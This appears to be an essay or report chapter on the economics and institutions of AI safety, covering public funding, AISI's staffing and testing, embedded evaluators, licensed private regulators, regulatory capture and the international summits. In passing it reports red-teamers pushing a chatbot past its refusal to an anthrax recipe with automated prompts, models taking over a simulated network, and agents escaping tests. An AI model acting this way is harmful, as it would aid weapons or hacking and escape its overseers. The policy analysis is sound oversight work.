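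AISI has also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones on cyber tasks. Hospitals and governments can use the estimate to plan their defences, but each developer involved would gain little from commissioning it. Research like this would probably not have appeared without public money. That doesn't show that AISI's whole budget was well spent, since nobody has compared its results with what the same money would have achieved in hospital security.

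### Does public money replace private money?

If a government pays for research that a company would have paid for anyway, it adds nothing. Economists call this *crowding out*. Most of the studies that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reviews found little or no crowding out. In American public radio, for example, each dollar from the government reduced private contributions by 12 to 19 cents, so stations still gained at least 81 cents. In a fundraising campaign for another station, listeners gave more when they heard about someone else's large donation.

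Radio listeners are a poor guide to AI companies, however. They give because they like the station or think it's fair to contribute, whereas a developer does much of its safety work to keep customers and avoid lawsuits. If AISI finds a flaw before release that the developer would otherwise have had to look for, the public has paid part of the developer's costs. Crowding out is probably greatest for this kind of testing and smallest for research that no company could sell. Blomquist and colleagues also worry that companies may invest less if others expect them to share what they discover.

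Britain's programmes have attracted private money. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million to the Alignment Project, about a fifth of the total, and Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services and several charitable funders also support it. The government's new AI Biosecurity Lab will receive £100 million from taxpayers and up to £200 million from companies, according to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026).

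The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because the lab cannot use what the companies are offering to pay a biologist's salary. OpenAI is offering computing power and credits for its models, and Anthropic is offering credits, access to models and technical help. If the companies have valued the credits at what they charge customers, providing them will also cost much less than £200 million.

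A contribution to a public programme does not prove that total spending has risen. OpenAI might otherwise have given its £5.6 million to a university. The government has told a UK Parliament committee that it hopes to draw in £1.5 billion of private research spending with £500 million of public money, but that target covers research in general and is not evidence of what has happened in AI safety.

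A funder could find out quite cheaply whether its grants pay for work that would not otherwise happen, by comparing applicants who only just won a grant with those who only just missed one. The two groups' projects are probably of similar quality. If most of the unsuccessful applicants found the money elsewhere and did the same work, the grants were largely replacing other funding, but if most gave up, the grants made a real difference. AISI could do this with its own applicants.

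### From market failure to government action

Even if companies buy too little safety research, a government might buy too much, or the wrong kind. The American economist Harold Demsetz made this objection in 1969 to Kenneth Arrow, who had argued that free markets underinvest in research. According to Econlib's *Harold Demsetz*, he accused Arrow of taking the "nirvana approach", which compares a real market with an ideal. He wanted economists to compare real institutions with one another.

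Harold Demsetz thought that the nirvana approach encouraged three fallacies, which the Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes. Each has a counterpart in AI safety. The first, "the grass is always greener", is to assume that a government will do well whatever a market does badly, although a ministry can choose poor projects or abandon a programme after one round. The second, "the free lunch", is to forget that a researcher who takes a public grant is no longer available for other work. The third, "the people could be different", is to expect officials and grant applicants to be less self-interested than company employees.

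Demsetz was right that we have to compare real institutions, but that comparison can still favour public funding. Companies publish safety research when it suits them. Charities have been generous, but a field that depends on a handful of donors can lose much of its income when one of them changes its mind. A government can also change its mind, as applicants to the Alignment Project found, but it has much more money to draw on and has to answer to voters for how it spends it. A mixture of all three is probably best for published research and evaluation methods, but companies are better placed than any government to work on product reliability.

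Samuelson's rule is also hard to apply. In the example with ten developers, officials would need to know that the first project was worth £8 million to each. Developers would have reason to understate that value if their tax depended on their answer, and to overstate it if taxpayers were paying. For catastrophic risks, even an honest answer would be a guess. Officials can use the rule to ask sensible questions about a budget, but not to calculate the right one.

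A tax may also leave some people worse off. Suppose the tenth developer would gain only £1 million from the first project. The total benefit would still be £73 million, but that developer would pay £3 million in tax and so lose £2 million. To justify taxing it, a government has to argue that the tax is fair as well as efficient. It might point out that the developer exposes the public to risk and should help pay to reduce it.

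Other critics deny that public goods need a government. In the nineteenth century, John Stuart Mill argued that the state had to provide lighthouses because nobody could make passing ships pay for the light. The economist Ronald Coase later showed that fees that ships paid at ports had funded many British lighthouses. Lighthouse owners could not stop a ship from using the light, but ports could turn away ships that didn't pay. Similarly, cloud providers could make safety checks a condition of renting computers to AI companies, and insurers could refuse to cover companies that skip them.

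Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics, showed that communities can also cooperate without a market or orders from the state. In the Swiss village of Törbel, farmers shared their summer pastures for centuries under a rule that nobody could graze more cows than they could feed over the winter. Ostrom found that such arrangements tended to last when membership was clearly defined and members helped make the rules, watched one another and punished offenders, lightly at first.

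Frontier developers meet the first of these conditions, because there are few of them and everyone knows who they are. They do badly on the third, because OpenAI cannot see what Anthropic is testing, whereas a farmer in Törbel could count a neighbour's cows. More importantly, farmers who overgrazed a pasture damaged their own grazing, but much of the harm from AI would fall on people outside the industry. Ostrom also mainly studied rivalrous resources such as pasture and fish, where every member notices when there is less to go round, while AI developers might notice nothing wrong until an accident.

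Coase's lighthouses are a better model for funding safety research, though they needed more help from the state than his argument suggests. Their owners could charge ships only because the Crown or Parliament had given them the right. A government could similarly require frontier developers to pay a levy based on how much computing power they use, and let independent scientists decide which safety research to fund with it. The companies creating the risk would then pay for the research, and none of them could free-ride on the others.

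## Expertise inside government, and whether it could be borrowed

A levy on AI companies could pay for safety research, but someone in government would still have to understand the results and tell ministers what to do about them. That person might be a civil servant, a contractor or a member of a charity that offers free help. Anyone arguing for a public laboratory therefore has to show that a government does better by employing experts than by borrowing them.

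### What a capable public body needs

*Institutional capacity*, a public body's ability to carry out its task, depends on staff, money, information, legal powers and independence. Strength in one rarely makes up for a shortage of another. A body with a hundred excellent scientists but no access to unreleased models can study only the models developers have already released. If it had full access but no scientists, it would not know how to test the models.

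In 1984 the sociologist Michael Mann distinguished two kinds of state power. *Despotic power* is what rulers can do without negotiating with anyone, and *infrastructural power* is their ability to carry out decisions throughout the country. A medieval king could have a man executed on a whim but could not have taxed everyone's wages, because he could not find out what anyone earned. A modern tax office can tax wages because employers report what they pay.

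Parliament could quickly give a minister the power to shut down a runaway AI agent. Using that power would be harder, since officials would have to know which data centre was running the agent, whom to call there and how to check that the agent had stopped. Mann later pointed out that infrastructural power works in both directions. A state that relies on companies for records and cooperation also gives those companies a way to influence it.

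Mann described whole states, while the political scientist Daniel Carpenter asked why some agencies within a state can follow their own judgement and others only do what politicians tell them. In *The Forging of Bureaucratic Autonomy* (2001), he compared three American departments between 1862 and 1928. Officials at the Post Office and the Department of Agriculture started ambitious programmes and won Congress over to them, while officials at the Interior Department mostly failed to. Carpenter concluded that an agency earns autonomy when its officials have aims of their own, can do something better than anyone else, and have a reputation for it among many different groups. Politicians hesitate to overrule such an agency because farmers, newspapers and business groups might all complain at once.

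Carpenter later studied reputation at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs may go on sale in the United States. In 1960 and 1961 one of its reviewers, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that was causing severe birth defects in other countries. Her refusal made the agency famous, and in 1962 Congress strengthened its powers, which gave drug companies more reason to respect its opinion. AISI can build a reputation in the same way, but while it can tell a developer about its doubts, it cannot stop the developer from releasing a model.

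### Hiring against the AI companies

AISI has about 200 staff, more than 100 of them technical, according to the Civil Service's *Director AISI*, an advertisement for one of the institute's two top jobs. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report from May, gave a total of roughly 100, which probably left out the policy, operations and security staff.

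The highest salary at AISI, excluding senior leaders, is £145,000. The Star reports that many of the staff turned down packages worth millions of dollars at AI companies. The government could hardly close that gap. Paying 100 technical staff £2 million a year each would cost £200 million a year, most of what the 2025 Spending Review gave AISI to cover several years. The institute can instead offer early access to several companies' models, work with the intelligence agencies and a chance to influence what a prime minister hears about AI. Some employees call their time there a "tour of duty", which suggests they do not expect to stay.

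Speed was another obstacle. British law normally requires departments to fill civil service jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time, whereas AI companies often get someone from application to first day in a week. In 2024 AISI raised this with the Civil Service Commission, the regulator that enforces the rule. The law lets the commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how it gave AISI "class approvals" to recruit a small number of people outside open competition, within agreed limits on the type of job and the method of selection.

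Candidates still have several technical and behavioural interviews. AISI reports regularly to the Civil Service Commission, which publishes the more senior appointments. The commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) includes a head of testing whom AISI appointed for 24 months. The commission was satisfied enough to raise the limit on exceptions and offer the same approach to other organisations.

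The commission was judging its own scheme, and its account shows that AISI could hire quickly, not that it hired the best people. Open competition also protects against managers hiring their friends, a real danger in a field as small as AI safety. And if a head of testing on a short appointment leaves after two years, the institute loses much of what that person learned about how each developer works. Some turnover is still desirable, because AI changes so fast that an expert who left industry ten years ago might be less useful than one who left last month.

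### What the institute has produced

Governments can keep knowledge when people leave by building it into software. AISI's testing program, Inspect, is free for anyone to use. A tester gives it a set of tasks, such as programs with hidden flaws, and specifies which tools the model may use and how to score its answers. Inspect then runs the tasks and records what the model did, so another team can repeat the test or find out why an attempt failed. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes, including the American one, already use it. By using it, other governments are borrowing British expertise, though they still have to decide which tasks are worth testing.

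By the end of March 2026 AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *DSIT annual report and accounts 2025 to 2026* (2026). It found major safety gaps in every leading model. Some of these tests are run by a *red team*, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses. In one session that the New York Times watched, four members asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it refused, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it produced a recipe. The team also got hacking advice out of what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours.

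The team tells developers what it finds, and they try to fix it. Its leader, Xander Davies, said that the companies strengthen their systems with AISI's help. A good measure of the improvement would be how much longer the next attack takes. If the time rises from six hours to six weeks, most criminals will probably give up, but an increase to seven hours would achieve very little.

When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 and kept it from the public, AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to test its safety. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement, and security experts cited them widely. The institute had already measured how fast AI was improving at hacking. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, success on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025, and the length of some tasks that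 AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months.

Newer models have gone far beyond those results. On 1 December 2026 AISI reported, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network without human help in every run they completed. An earlier OpenAI model had never managed it. The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because nobody was defending the network and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start, so it does not show that they could break into any well-defended company. But a government that had waited for a real attack to find out what these models can do would have learned it much later and after much more harm.

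Two days before that report, AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that, without a change of direction, AI's abilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were "highly uncertain" about this. The Straits Times reports that they also found no reliable evidence that today's safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day.

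ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), a German blog post, reports some of the letter's evidence. OpenAI said that for each day its average researcher works, the AI agents they direct now do nearly six eight-hour days of work, up from half a day at the start of the year. Anthropic reported that AI models lead 26% of its research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated from companies' internal data that this use of AI has about doubled the speed at which models improve.

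If this summary is accurate, AISI borrowed some of its most important evidence from the companies and from METR. It added a judgement about what the evidence meant, from people with no AI product to sell. The day before he received the letter, Burnham had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who know more about their own models than AISI does but whose businesses would gain or lose from his decisions. AISI has an interest too, because alarm about AI helps it win funding, and ministers had promised it another £120 million a month earlier. But its directors admitted uncertainty, which makes the warning more credible.

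### Washington and Brussels

CAISI will receive about $10 million this year, according to The Star, which also reports that AISI has £360 million of government backing. The British figure may cover several years, but the £240 million from the 2025 Spending Review, spread over four years, would still come to £60 million a year, or about $80 million, eight times CAISI's budget. If each American expert cost $400,000 a year, including overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 of them and leave nothing for computing.

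The American centre, CAISI, makes up for some of this through its position. The largest Western developers are American, so the US government can regulate them at home, and CAISI can consult US intelligence agencies. CAISI also has a narrower task than AISI, which studies political persuasion and whether models can detect that they are being tested, as well as cyberattacks and weapons. Even so, CAISI's funding is small for the country that produces most of the world's frontier models.

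The EU AI Office has strong legal powers, but the unit that evaluates models has only 36 people. AISI has about three times as many technical experts as that unit, but none of the Office's powers. In 2025 the European Commission tried to bring in outside expertise by offering contracts worth about €9 million for help assessing dangerous models.

Its powers still affect the quality of its expertise. A company that might be fined 3% of its turnover has good reason to answer questions fully, and evaluators who get full answers can do more with fewer colleagues. But companies may tell a regulator only what the law requires, and may speak more freely to AISI because it cannot punish them.

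Elsewhere, governments have found it easier to create offices than to fill them with people who can test models. In *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, a study of 24 countries led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) found most of them relatively well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study relied on public information, so it may have missed secret work by intelligence agencies. It also assessed what countries had set up, not how well those arrangements work.

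### Do only governments have the knowledge?

A few days after Sunak claimed that only governments can properly assess risks to national security, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) repeated the claim and explained that such evaluations "require access to very sensitive knowledge".

To judge whether a model makes a biological attack more likely, a tester has to find out what the model can explain, whether that goes beyond what an attacker could learn from a textbook, and whether any group that could use it is trying to. University biologists can answer the first question and much of the second. Only intelligence agencies are likely to know which groups have tried to make a biological weapon and where they got stuck. If a group has the right pathogen but cannot keep it alive, a model that solves that one problem is much more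 dangerous than its average score on a biology test suggests.

Nuclear weapons design is the best example of knowledge that a private tester lacks. American law treats much of this information as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. A company could not lawfully collect the correct answers it would need to check its model's answers about bomb design. Anthropic therefore worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the American stockpile. The agency tested Anthropic's models and helped the company build a filter for dangerous conversations about nuclear technology.

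But not everyone who holds this knowledge is a government employee. Contractors run Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and still designs American nuclear weapons, and a private consortium ran Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment until 2021. Both governments shared their most dangerous secrets with outsiders after vetting them and providing secure buildings. A government could do the same for METR or Apollo Research. So the claim that only governments can run these tests is too strong. A government has to take part in the most sensitive tests, because only it can decide who may see its secrets, but its own employees do not have to carry them out.

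Governments still have good practical reasons to employ some testers directly. Each additional person with access to a secret could leak it. Intelligence officers may also speak more openly to former colleagues, and a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, served as AISI's interim director. A public body can pass warnings between rival companies. If AISI discovers a trick that gets round one company's safeguards, it can try it on other companies' models, whereas a firm under contract to one developer might have to keep the discovery confidential. In 2023 the department hoped AISI would become a trusted intermediary of this kind, partly because competition law limits what companies can tell one another.

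Secrecy also makes the institute's work harder to judge. AISI's published research agenda leaves out the details of its work on "dual-use science", research that could help people make weapons as well as medicines. That is sensible, but outsiders therefore cannot tell how much the classified knowledge improves the results. The government could find out by having two teams assess the same models, one with access to secret intelligence and one without. If both nearly always reached the same conclusions, there would be little reason to reserve the work for people with security clearance.

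### Assessors inside the companies

Some outside assessors may now have better access to AI companies than AISI's staff do. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. A month later OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for a delay.

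People working inside a company can examine models that it keeps for its own use, like the one that did most of the hacking at Hugging Face. Testing before release cannot cover those models. Insiders can also watch a model during its development and ask the engineers about anything odd. The New York Times reported in May that AISI's researchers did not receive information about how companies train their top models, so six people from a non-profit may know more about Anthropic's methods than the British government does.

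However, the comparison with banks makes the oversight of Anthropic look stronger than it is. A bank examiner works for a public regulator that has a legal right to inspect the bank and can order changes if the examiner finds something alarming. METR works at Anthropic by invitation. If its reports became embarrassing enough, Anthropic could let the arrangement lapse, and METR could do little except tell the public.

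If about 30,000 AI agents work at once on Anthropic's internal platform, as ai-monitor reports, six people cannot check all of their work. But six people can examine Anthropic's own monitoring and look closely at a sample. Auditors treat a large company's accounts the same way, and it works reasonably well as long as the auditor, not the company, chooses the sample.

A government could borrow this expertise by legally requiring each frontier developer to admit an approved assessor. The law could also let the assessor report serious dangers directly to the government and stop the company from dismissing an assessor without a good reason. METR would still do the assessments, but its access would no longer depend on Anthropic's goodwill.

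### Licensed private regulators

In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed that private organisations do much more than assess. Governments would license private regulators and require AI companies to buy regulation from one of them.

Suppose a government decides that AI agents must not escape from tests more than once in a million runs. Several private regulators apply for licences, and each has to show how it would keep companies within that limit. One might send inspectors to check every test environment, while another might sell monitoring software that stops an agent as soon as it contacts an outside computer. A developer chooses a regulator, pays it and must follow its rules. The government audits the regulators and withdraws the licence of any that lets too many agents escape.

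This plan is attractive because elected politicians decide how much risk is acceptable, and people with technical skill compete to find the cheapest way to stay within that limit. A private regulator could also match the salaries that AISI cannot, because its fees would come from the industry. A small state with no experts of its own could accept regulators that a larger country had already licensed and audited.

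The danger is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. European medical device regulation has long relied on private bodies that manufacturers choose and pay. One of them, TÜV Rheinland, approved the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse, a French company that made breast implants. In 2010 French officials discovered that the company had been filling many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. The EU's highest court later held that the rules did not generally oblige such a body to inspect devices or make surprise visits. A body that had done so voluntarily might have lost customers to a more lenient competitor.

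Hadfield and Clark rely on the government to prevent this by punishing regulators that miss the goal. That should work for escapes from tests, provided companies cannot hide them, because there will be enough to count. It works badly for rare disasters, because a clean record proves little. A lax regulator that allowed a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe each year would still have about a 99% chance of avoiding one for ten years. The government would therefore have to study the regulators' methods, and it needs its own experts to do that.

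The plan also needs a legislature to set the goals and courts to enforce them. Hadfield and Freedman accept the general point in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. They hold that private governance can do things that governments cannot, but that some things only governments can do. Clark's company, Anthropic, would also be one of the companies choosing its own regulator. That does not make the proposal wrong, but it is a reason to look hard at who would control the licences.

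Cavanaugh and Camilleri have a more modest plan for Britain. AISI would help decide what private testers must be able to do before they may examine AI for critical infrastructure, and the UK Accreditation Service, which already certifies laboratories, would certify the firms that qualify. This would create a supply of reliable testers without giving them the power to regulate. It would also make good use of AISI's scarce staff, since an expert who sets a standard for twenty firms can affect more tests than one who runs the tests personally.

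British nuclear regulators expect the operator of a nuclear site to remain an "intelligent customer" when it hires contractors, meaning that it must keep enough expertise of its own to specify the work, understand it and judge the result. The same standard suits governments. The small state with vulnerable hospitals needs a few people, rather than 100 researchers, who can read an AISI report, work out which of its hospitals are in danger and notice when a consultant is selling it something useless. Britain needs many more experts because it advises other countries and deals with developers directly.

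### Dependence and capture

Experts inside government can still end up serving the companies they study. *Regulatory capture* happens when an industry gets a public body to make decisions that serve the industry's interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often obtain regulation for their own benefit, for example to keep out competitors. Carpenter and the historian David Moss later warned against treating every decision that pleases an industry as capture. They wanted evidence that the decision harmed the public and that the industry had deliberately brought it about.

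AISI's weakest point is its reliance on companies for access to their models. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to AISI for testing. Later that month the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the institute, which lost access for 17 days. This dependence gives AISI a reason to avoid offending developers. It might delay an unflattering result or describe it vaguely, even if no one asked it to.

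The public record suggests that capture has not gone very far. AISI has announced that it found major gaps in every leading model and has published how badly a simulated network fared against OpenAI's latest products, which a captured institute would be unlikely to do. But AISI keeps a good deal of its research private, and outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished results are more embarrassing than the published ones. An independent reviewer with security clearance could compare the two every year.

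The effect of staff moving between government and industry is harder to judge. AISI needs people who have built frontier models, and several of its senior staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some will presumably go back. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But in a 2015 study of lawyers at the US Securities and Exchange Commission, Ed deHaan and colleagues found that the prospect of a private job was mostly associated with tougher enforcement, perhaps because winning hard cases makes a lawyer more attractive to employers. The incentives of AISI's red team are probably closer to those of the lawyers, since breaking a company's safeguards is a good way to impress it, while officials who advise on whether to regulate have incentives closer to the patent examiners'.

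Money can also create a conflict. Ian Hogarth, an investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic. He sold his stake after joining, when the company was worth a small fraction of its later value. Selling was expensive for him, but it removed the conflict completely, which a promise to stay out of certain meetings would not have done.

Britain's research agency ARIA, which funds Safeguarded AI, tried such a promise in 2026. Its chair, Matt Clifford, had been an AI adviser to the prime minister. On 31 July officials learned that he intended to take a job at Anthropic, and in August they agreed safeguards that would let him hold both posts. The appointment became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, described the job in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance*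 (2026) as "a global lobbying role" and said that keeping both posts created "a clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would stop Anthropic from obtaining valuable information through ARIA, and whether any conflict would be too serious to manage by recusal (withdrawing from particular decisions).

Clifford resigned as chair on 6 September. Onwurah responded that questions remained, according to Times Higher Education's *Matt Clifford resigns as Aria chair over Anthropic role* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), replied to her on 18 September that Clifford would stay until 6 November to allow an orderly handover. Until then, Clifford had to withdraw from any decision that might disproportionately benefit Anthropic, and ARIA could not agree any partnership with the company. ARIA also had to report to the department every two weeks on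 how it was using these safeguards.

McDonald answered most of the questions about process and asked officials to consider stronger rules, but he did not answer the most important question, which was what kind of conflict would be too serious for recusal to resolve. A chair can leave the room when the board discusses Anthropic, but ARIA funds a good deal of AI research, and knowing which projects it considers promising could help any developer. Clifford would still have known this when he went to his other job. Officials had judged in August that he could keep both posts, and he stepped down only after the appointment became public.

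None of this shows that ARIA favoured Anthropic, and by the standard of Carpenter and Moss the case was a conflict of interest, not proven capture. But it shows why a government should set rules for staff who leave to join developers before it needs them. Banning staff from working for developers for two years after they leave would protect AISI's independence, but it would also deter people who already give up most of their pay to work there. A better rule would require staff to disclose any job talks, take them off work involving that company at once, and pay them for a waiting period of a few months if they had seen secrets belonging to the company's rivals.

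Parliament also must be able to question the experts. In July 2026 a UK Parliament committee asked to meet AISI for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The committee waited almost two months for a reply, and AISI then proposed a date when members would be away. The institute may have been busy, but legislators who cannot get a meeting will struggle to tell whether it is independent of the companies, or of the ministers it advises.

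## Convening: bringing companies and other states to agree

If British experts discover that a company in California or Beijing is training a dangerous model, British ministers cannot order the company to stop. They have to persuade the company or the government that can regulate it. That takes *convening power*, the ability to bring parties together and get them to agree.

Convening differs from command and payment because companies are neither legally required to attend nor paid to do so. Governments often combine the three. A minister who asks developers for a voluntary promise while parliament considers an AI bill is relying partly on command, since the developers may sign to make the bill look unnecessary. Governments can also offer money. According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), Britain and its partners used the summit to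 announce £80 million for AI projects in Africa. This offered some of the poorer countries at the summit a tangible benefit.

### How a meeting can change behaviour

A state's invitation is hard to refuse when most of the others invited accept. If a prime minister invites the heads of ten AI companies and nine accept, the tenth has to explain to customers, staff and journalists why it would not discuss safety. The pressure to explain is much weaker if five refuse.

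A meeting also sets a deadline. Officials who could argue over a text for years have to settle it before their ministers are due to sign. Shared evidence can narrow disputes of fact. Two governments that disagree about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen may agree once they have read the same test results, though they may still disagree about how much risk to accept. If a company makes its promise in public, other people can later check whether the company kept it.

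Whether convening is enough depends on what each party would gain by breaking the agreement. Suppose two developers could each delay a release for a month of safety tests. If both delay, each avoids accidents that would have cost it £5 million. If only one delays, it loses £20 million of sales. If its rival would gain only £2 million of those sales, because most customers would wait, the rival does better by delaying too, and a meeting at which both promise to delay may be enough. If the rival would gain £15 million, it does better by breaking its promise, so the agreement needs inspections and penalties, which a convener cannot impose.

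### Bletchley Park, November 2023

About 150 people came to Bletchley Park, including ministers from 28 countries and the EU, heads of AI companies, academics and a few campaigners. Sunak had been criticised at home for inviting China. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he said that some people had opposed the invitation and others had thought an agreement with China impossible, and that "both were wrong".

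Every government at the 2023 AI Safety Summit, including those of the United States and China, endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), which says that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration contains no legal duties. Governments "resolve" to cooperate, support research and meet again, and each remains free to regulate as it likes. In *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, Kinnard (2023) called the achievements "arguably modest" and noted that binding rules had never been a goal.

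The second day was for a smaller group, without China. Ten countries, the EU and the main Western developers agreed that governments should help test new models before release. The wording in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) is cautious, since governments only "plan" to invest in testing and share results. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the summits as having two tracks, a large one that included China and another limited to American allies. The split was sensible, because China would probably not have let a British institute examine its companies' models, and the United States would not have shared test results with China.

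The British and American institutes published their first joint tests of unreleased models, from Anthropic and OpenAI, about a year later. Some participants had already doubted that voluntary commitments would be enough. The chair's summary records several suggesting that governments would eventually have to put them into law.

A host also decides who takes part. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reports that Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, one of three civil society representatives at the summit, welcomed the testing but warned that a few companies might become even more dominant. Companies that help to draft their own promises are likely to choose ones that they can afford to keep and smaller competitors cannot.

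### Seoul, May 2024

Six months later Britain and South Korea co-hosted a summit where they asked much more of companies. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu AI from China and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, each promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks and at what point a risk would become intolerable. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below that point. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) gives the deadline for publishing the frameworks as the next summit, in France in early 2025. It also quotes the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who welcomed the promises but said that regulation would have to accompany them.

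The promises were not legally binding, but they were specific enough to check. METR's undated list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, shows that ten of the original sixteen companies eventually published a framework. Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute did not. IBM only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Four more companies joined after Seoul. Magic and Nvidia published frameworks, but 01.AI and Minimax did not, so none of the three Chinese signatories, including Zhipu AI, had published one.

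Governments did less. Ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration (Freshfields, *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*). China did not, though it signed the statement at the next summit, in France (*From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025). A wider group of 27 countries and the EU agreed to work out risk thresholds of their own (Computer Weekly, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*). They hoped to have proposals ready for the French summit (UK government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*), but more than two years later they had not agreed on any.

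### Paris and New Delhi

France dropped "safety" from the title of its February 2025 summit, invited people from about 100 countries and, with India as co-chair, gave most of the programme to jobs, culture and public access to AI. Some 60 countries, including China, signed a non-binding statement on inclusive and sustainable AI.

The United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's statement. Vice President JD Vance told the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and objected to foreign governments tightening the rules on American companies. The British government had almost the opposite complaint, that the statement was not clear enough about how global governance would work and did not deal properly with national security. Ministers denied following Washington, but it was awkward for the country that had started the summits to reject the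 third one's conclusions.

India held the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. More than 80 countries and international organisations endorsed its declaration, including the United States, Britain and China. The declaration was voluntary and mostly about spreading AI's benefits. Several developers also promised to share aggregated data on how people use their models and to test those models in more languages. The American delegation supported the declaration but said at the summit that it totally rejected global governance of AI.

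Support for the summits' statements grew from 29 governments to more than 80 while the safety commitments became weaker. The two changes are probably related, because a host that wants as many signatures as possible will remove whatever anyone objects to. In 2025 and 2026, several governments objected to anything that sounded like regulation.

### Institutes and scientific panels

The summits' longer-lasting results are the institutions they started. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) credits Bletchley with AI safety institutes in Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada. This somewhat overstates the summit's role, since Britain announced its institute beforehand and the EU needed an office to enforce the AI Act anyway. Japan, South Korea and Canada are better evidence of the summit's influence, since all three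 founded institutes within about a year.

At the Seoul summit, governments agreed to link their AI safety institutes in a network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 with nine countries and the EU as members. The institutes test the same model separately and compare their results, which shows whether a finding depends on who did the testing. The network cannot require anyone to provide a model. In December 2025 its members replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", and Britain took over as coordinator.

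Many countries are still outside the network. Segun and colleagues found no dedicated AI safety institute in Africa, and only 26.8% of the African states they measured showed any concrete activity on AI's safety, accuracy or reliability. Kenya belongs to the network, but most of the continent depends on what the members decide to share. The gaps extend beyond Africa. Qiao and colleagues found that sharing information about risks across borders and practising joint responses were among the clearest weaknesses in the 24 countries they studied.

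The Bletchley summit also led to the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, the first full report in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. About 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominated advisers. The report sets out what researchers know about AI's capabilities and risks and where they disagree, without recommending policies. The United States supported the first report but not the second.

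The UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of its own in August 2025, with 40 members who serve as individuals and cannot deal with military AI. The Assembly approved the members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. This panel has a better claim to represent the world, because a small state's vote on its membership counts as much as China's.

Neither body has copied the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's practice of having governments approve the summary of each report line by line. This practice does the most to make the panel hard to ignore, because governments cannot easily dispute findings they have approved. It is slow, and slowness is a bigger problem in AI than in climate science, but without it a government can accept Bengio's report and then ignore it.

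### The White House Accord

The American government, which had become wary of international summits, then convened companies at home. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the companies promised four layers of protection for frontier models: safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. The accord leaves room for later federal legislation. Amazon and Microsoft, which both signed at Seoul, did not sign this accord.

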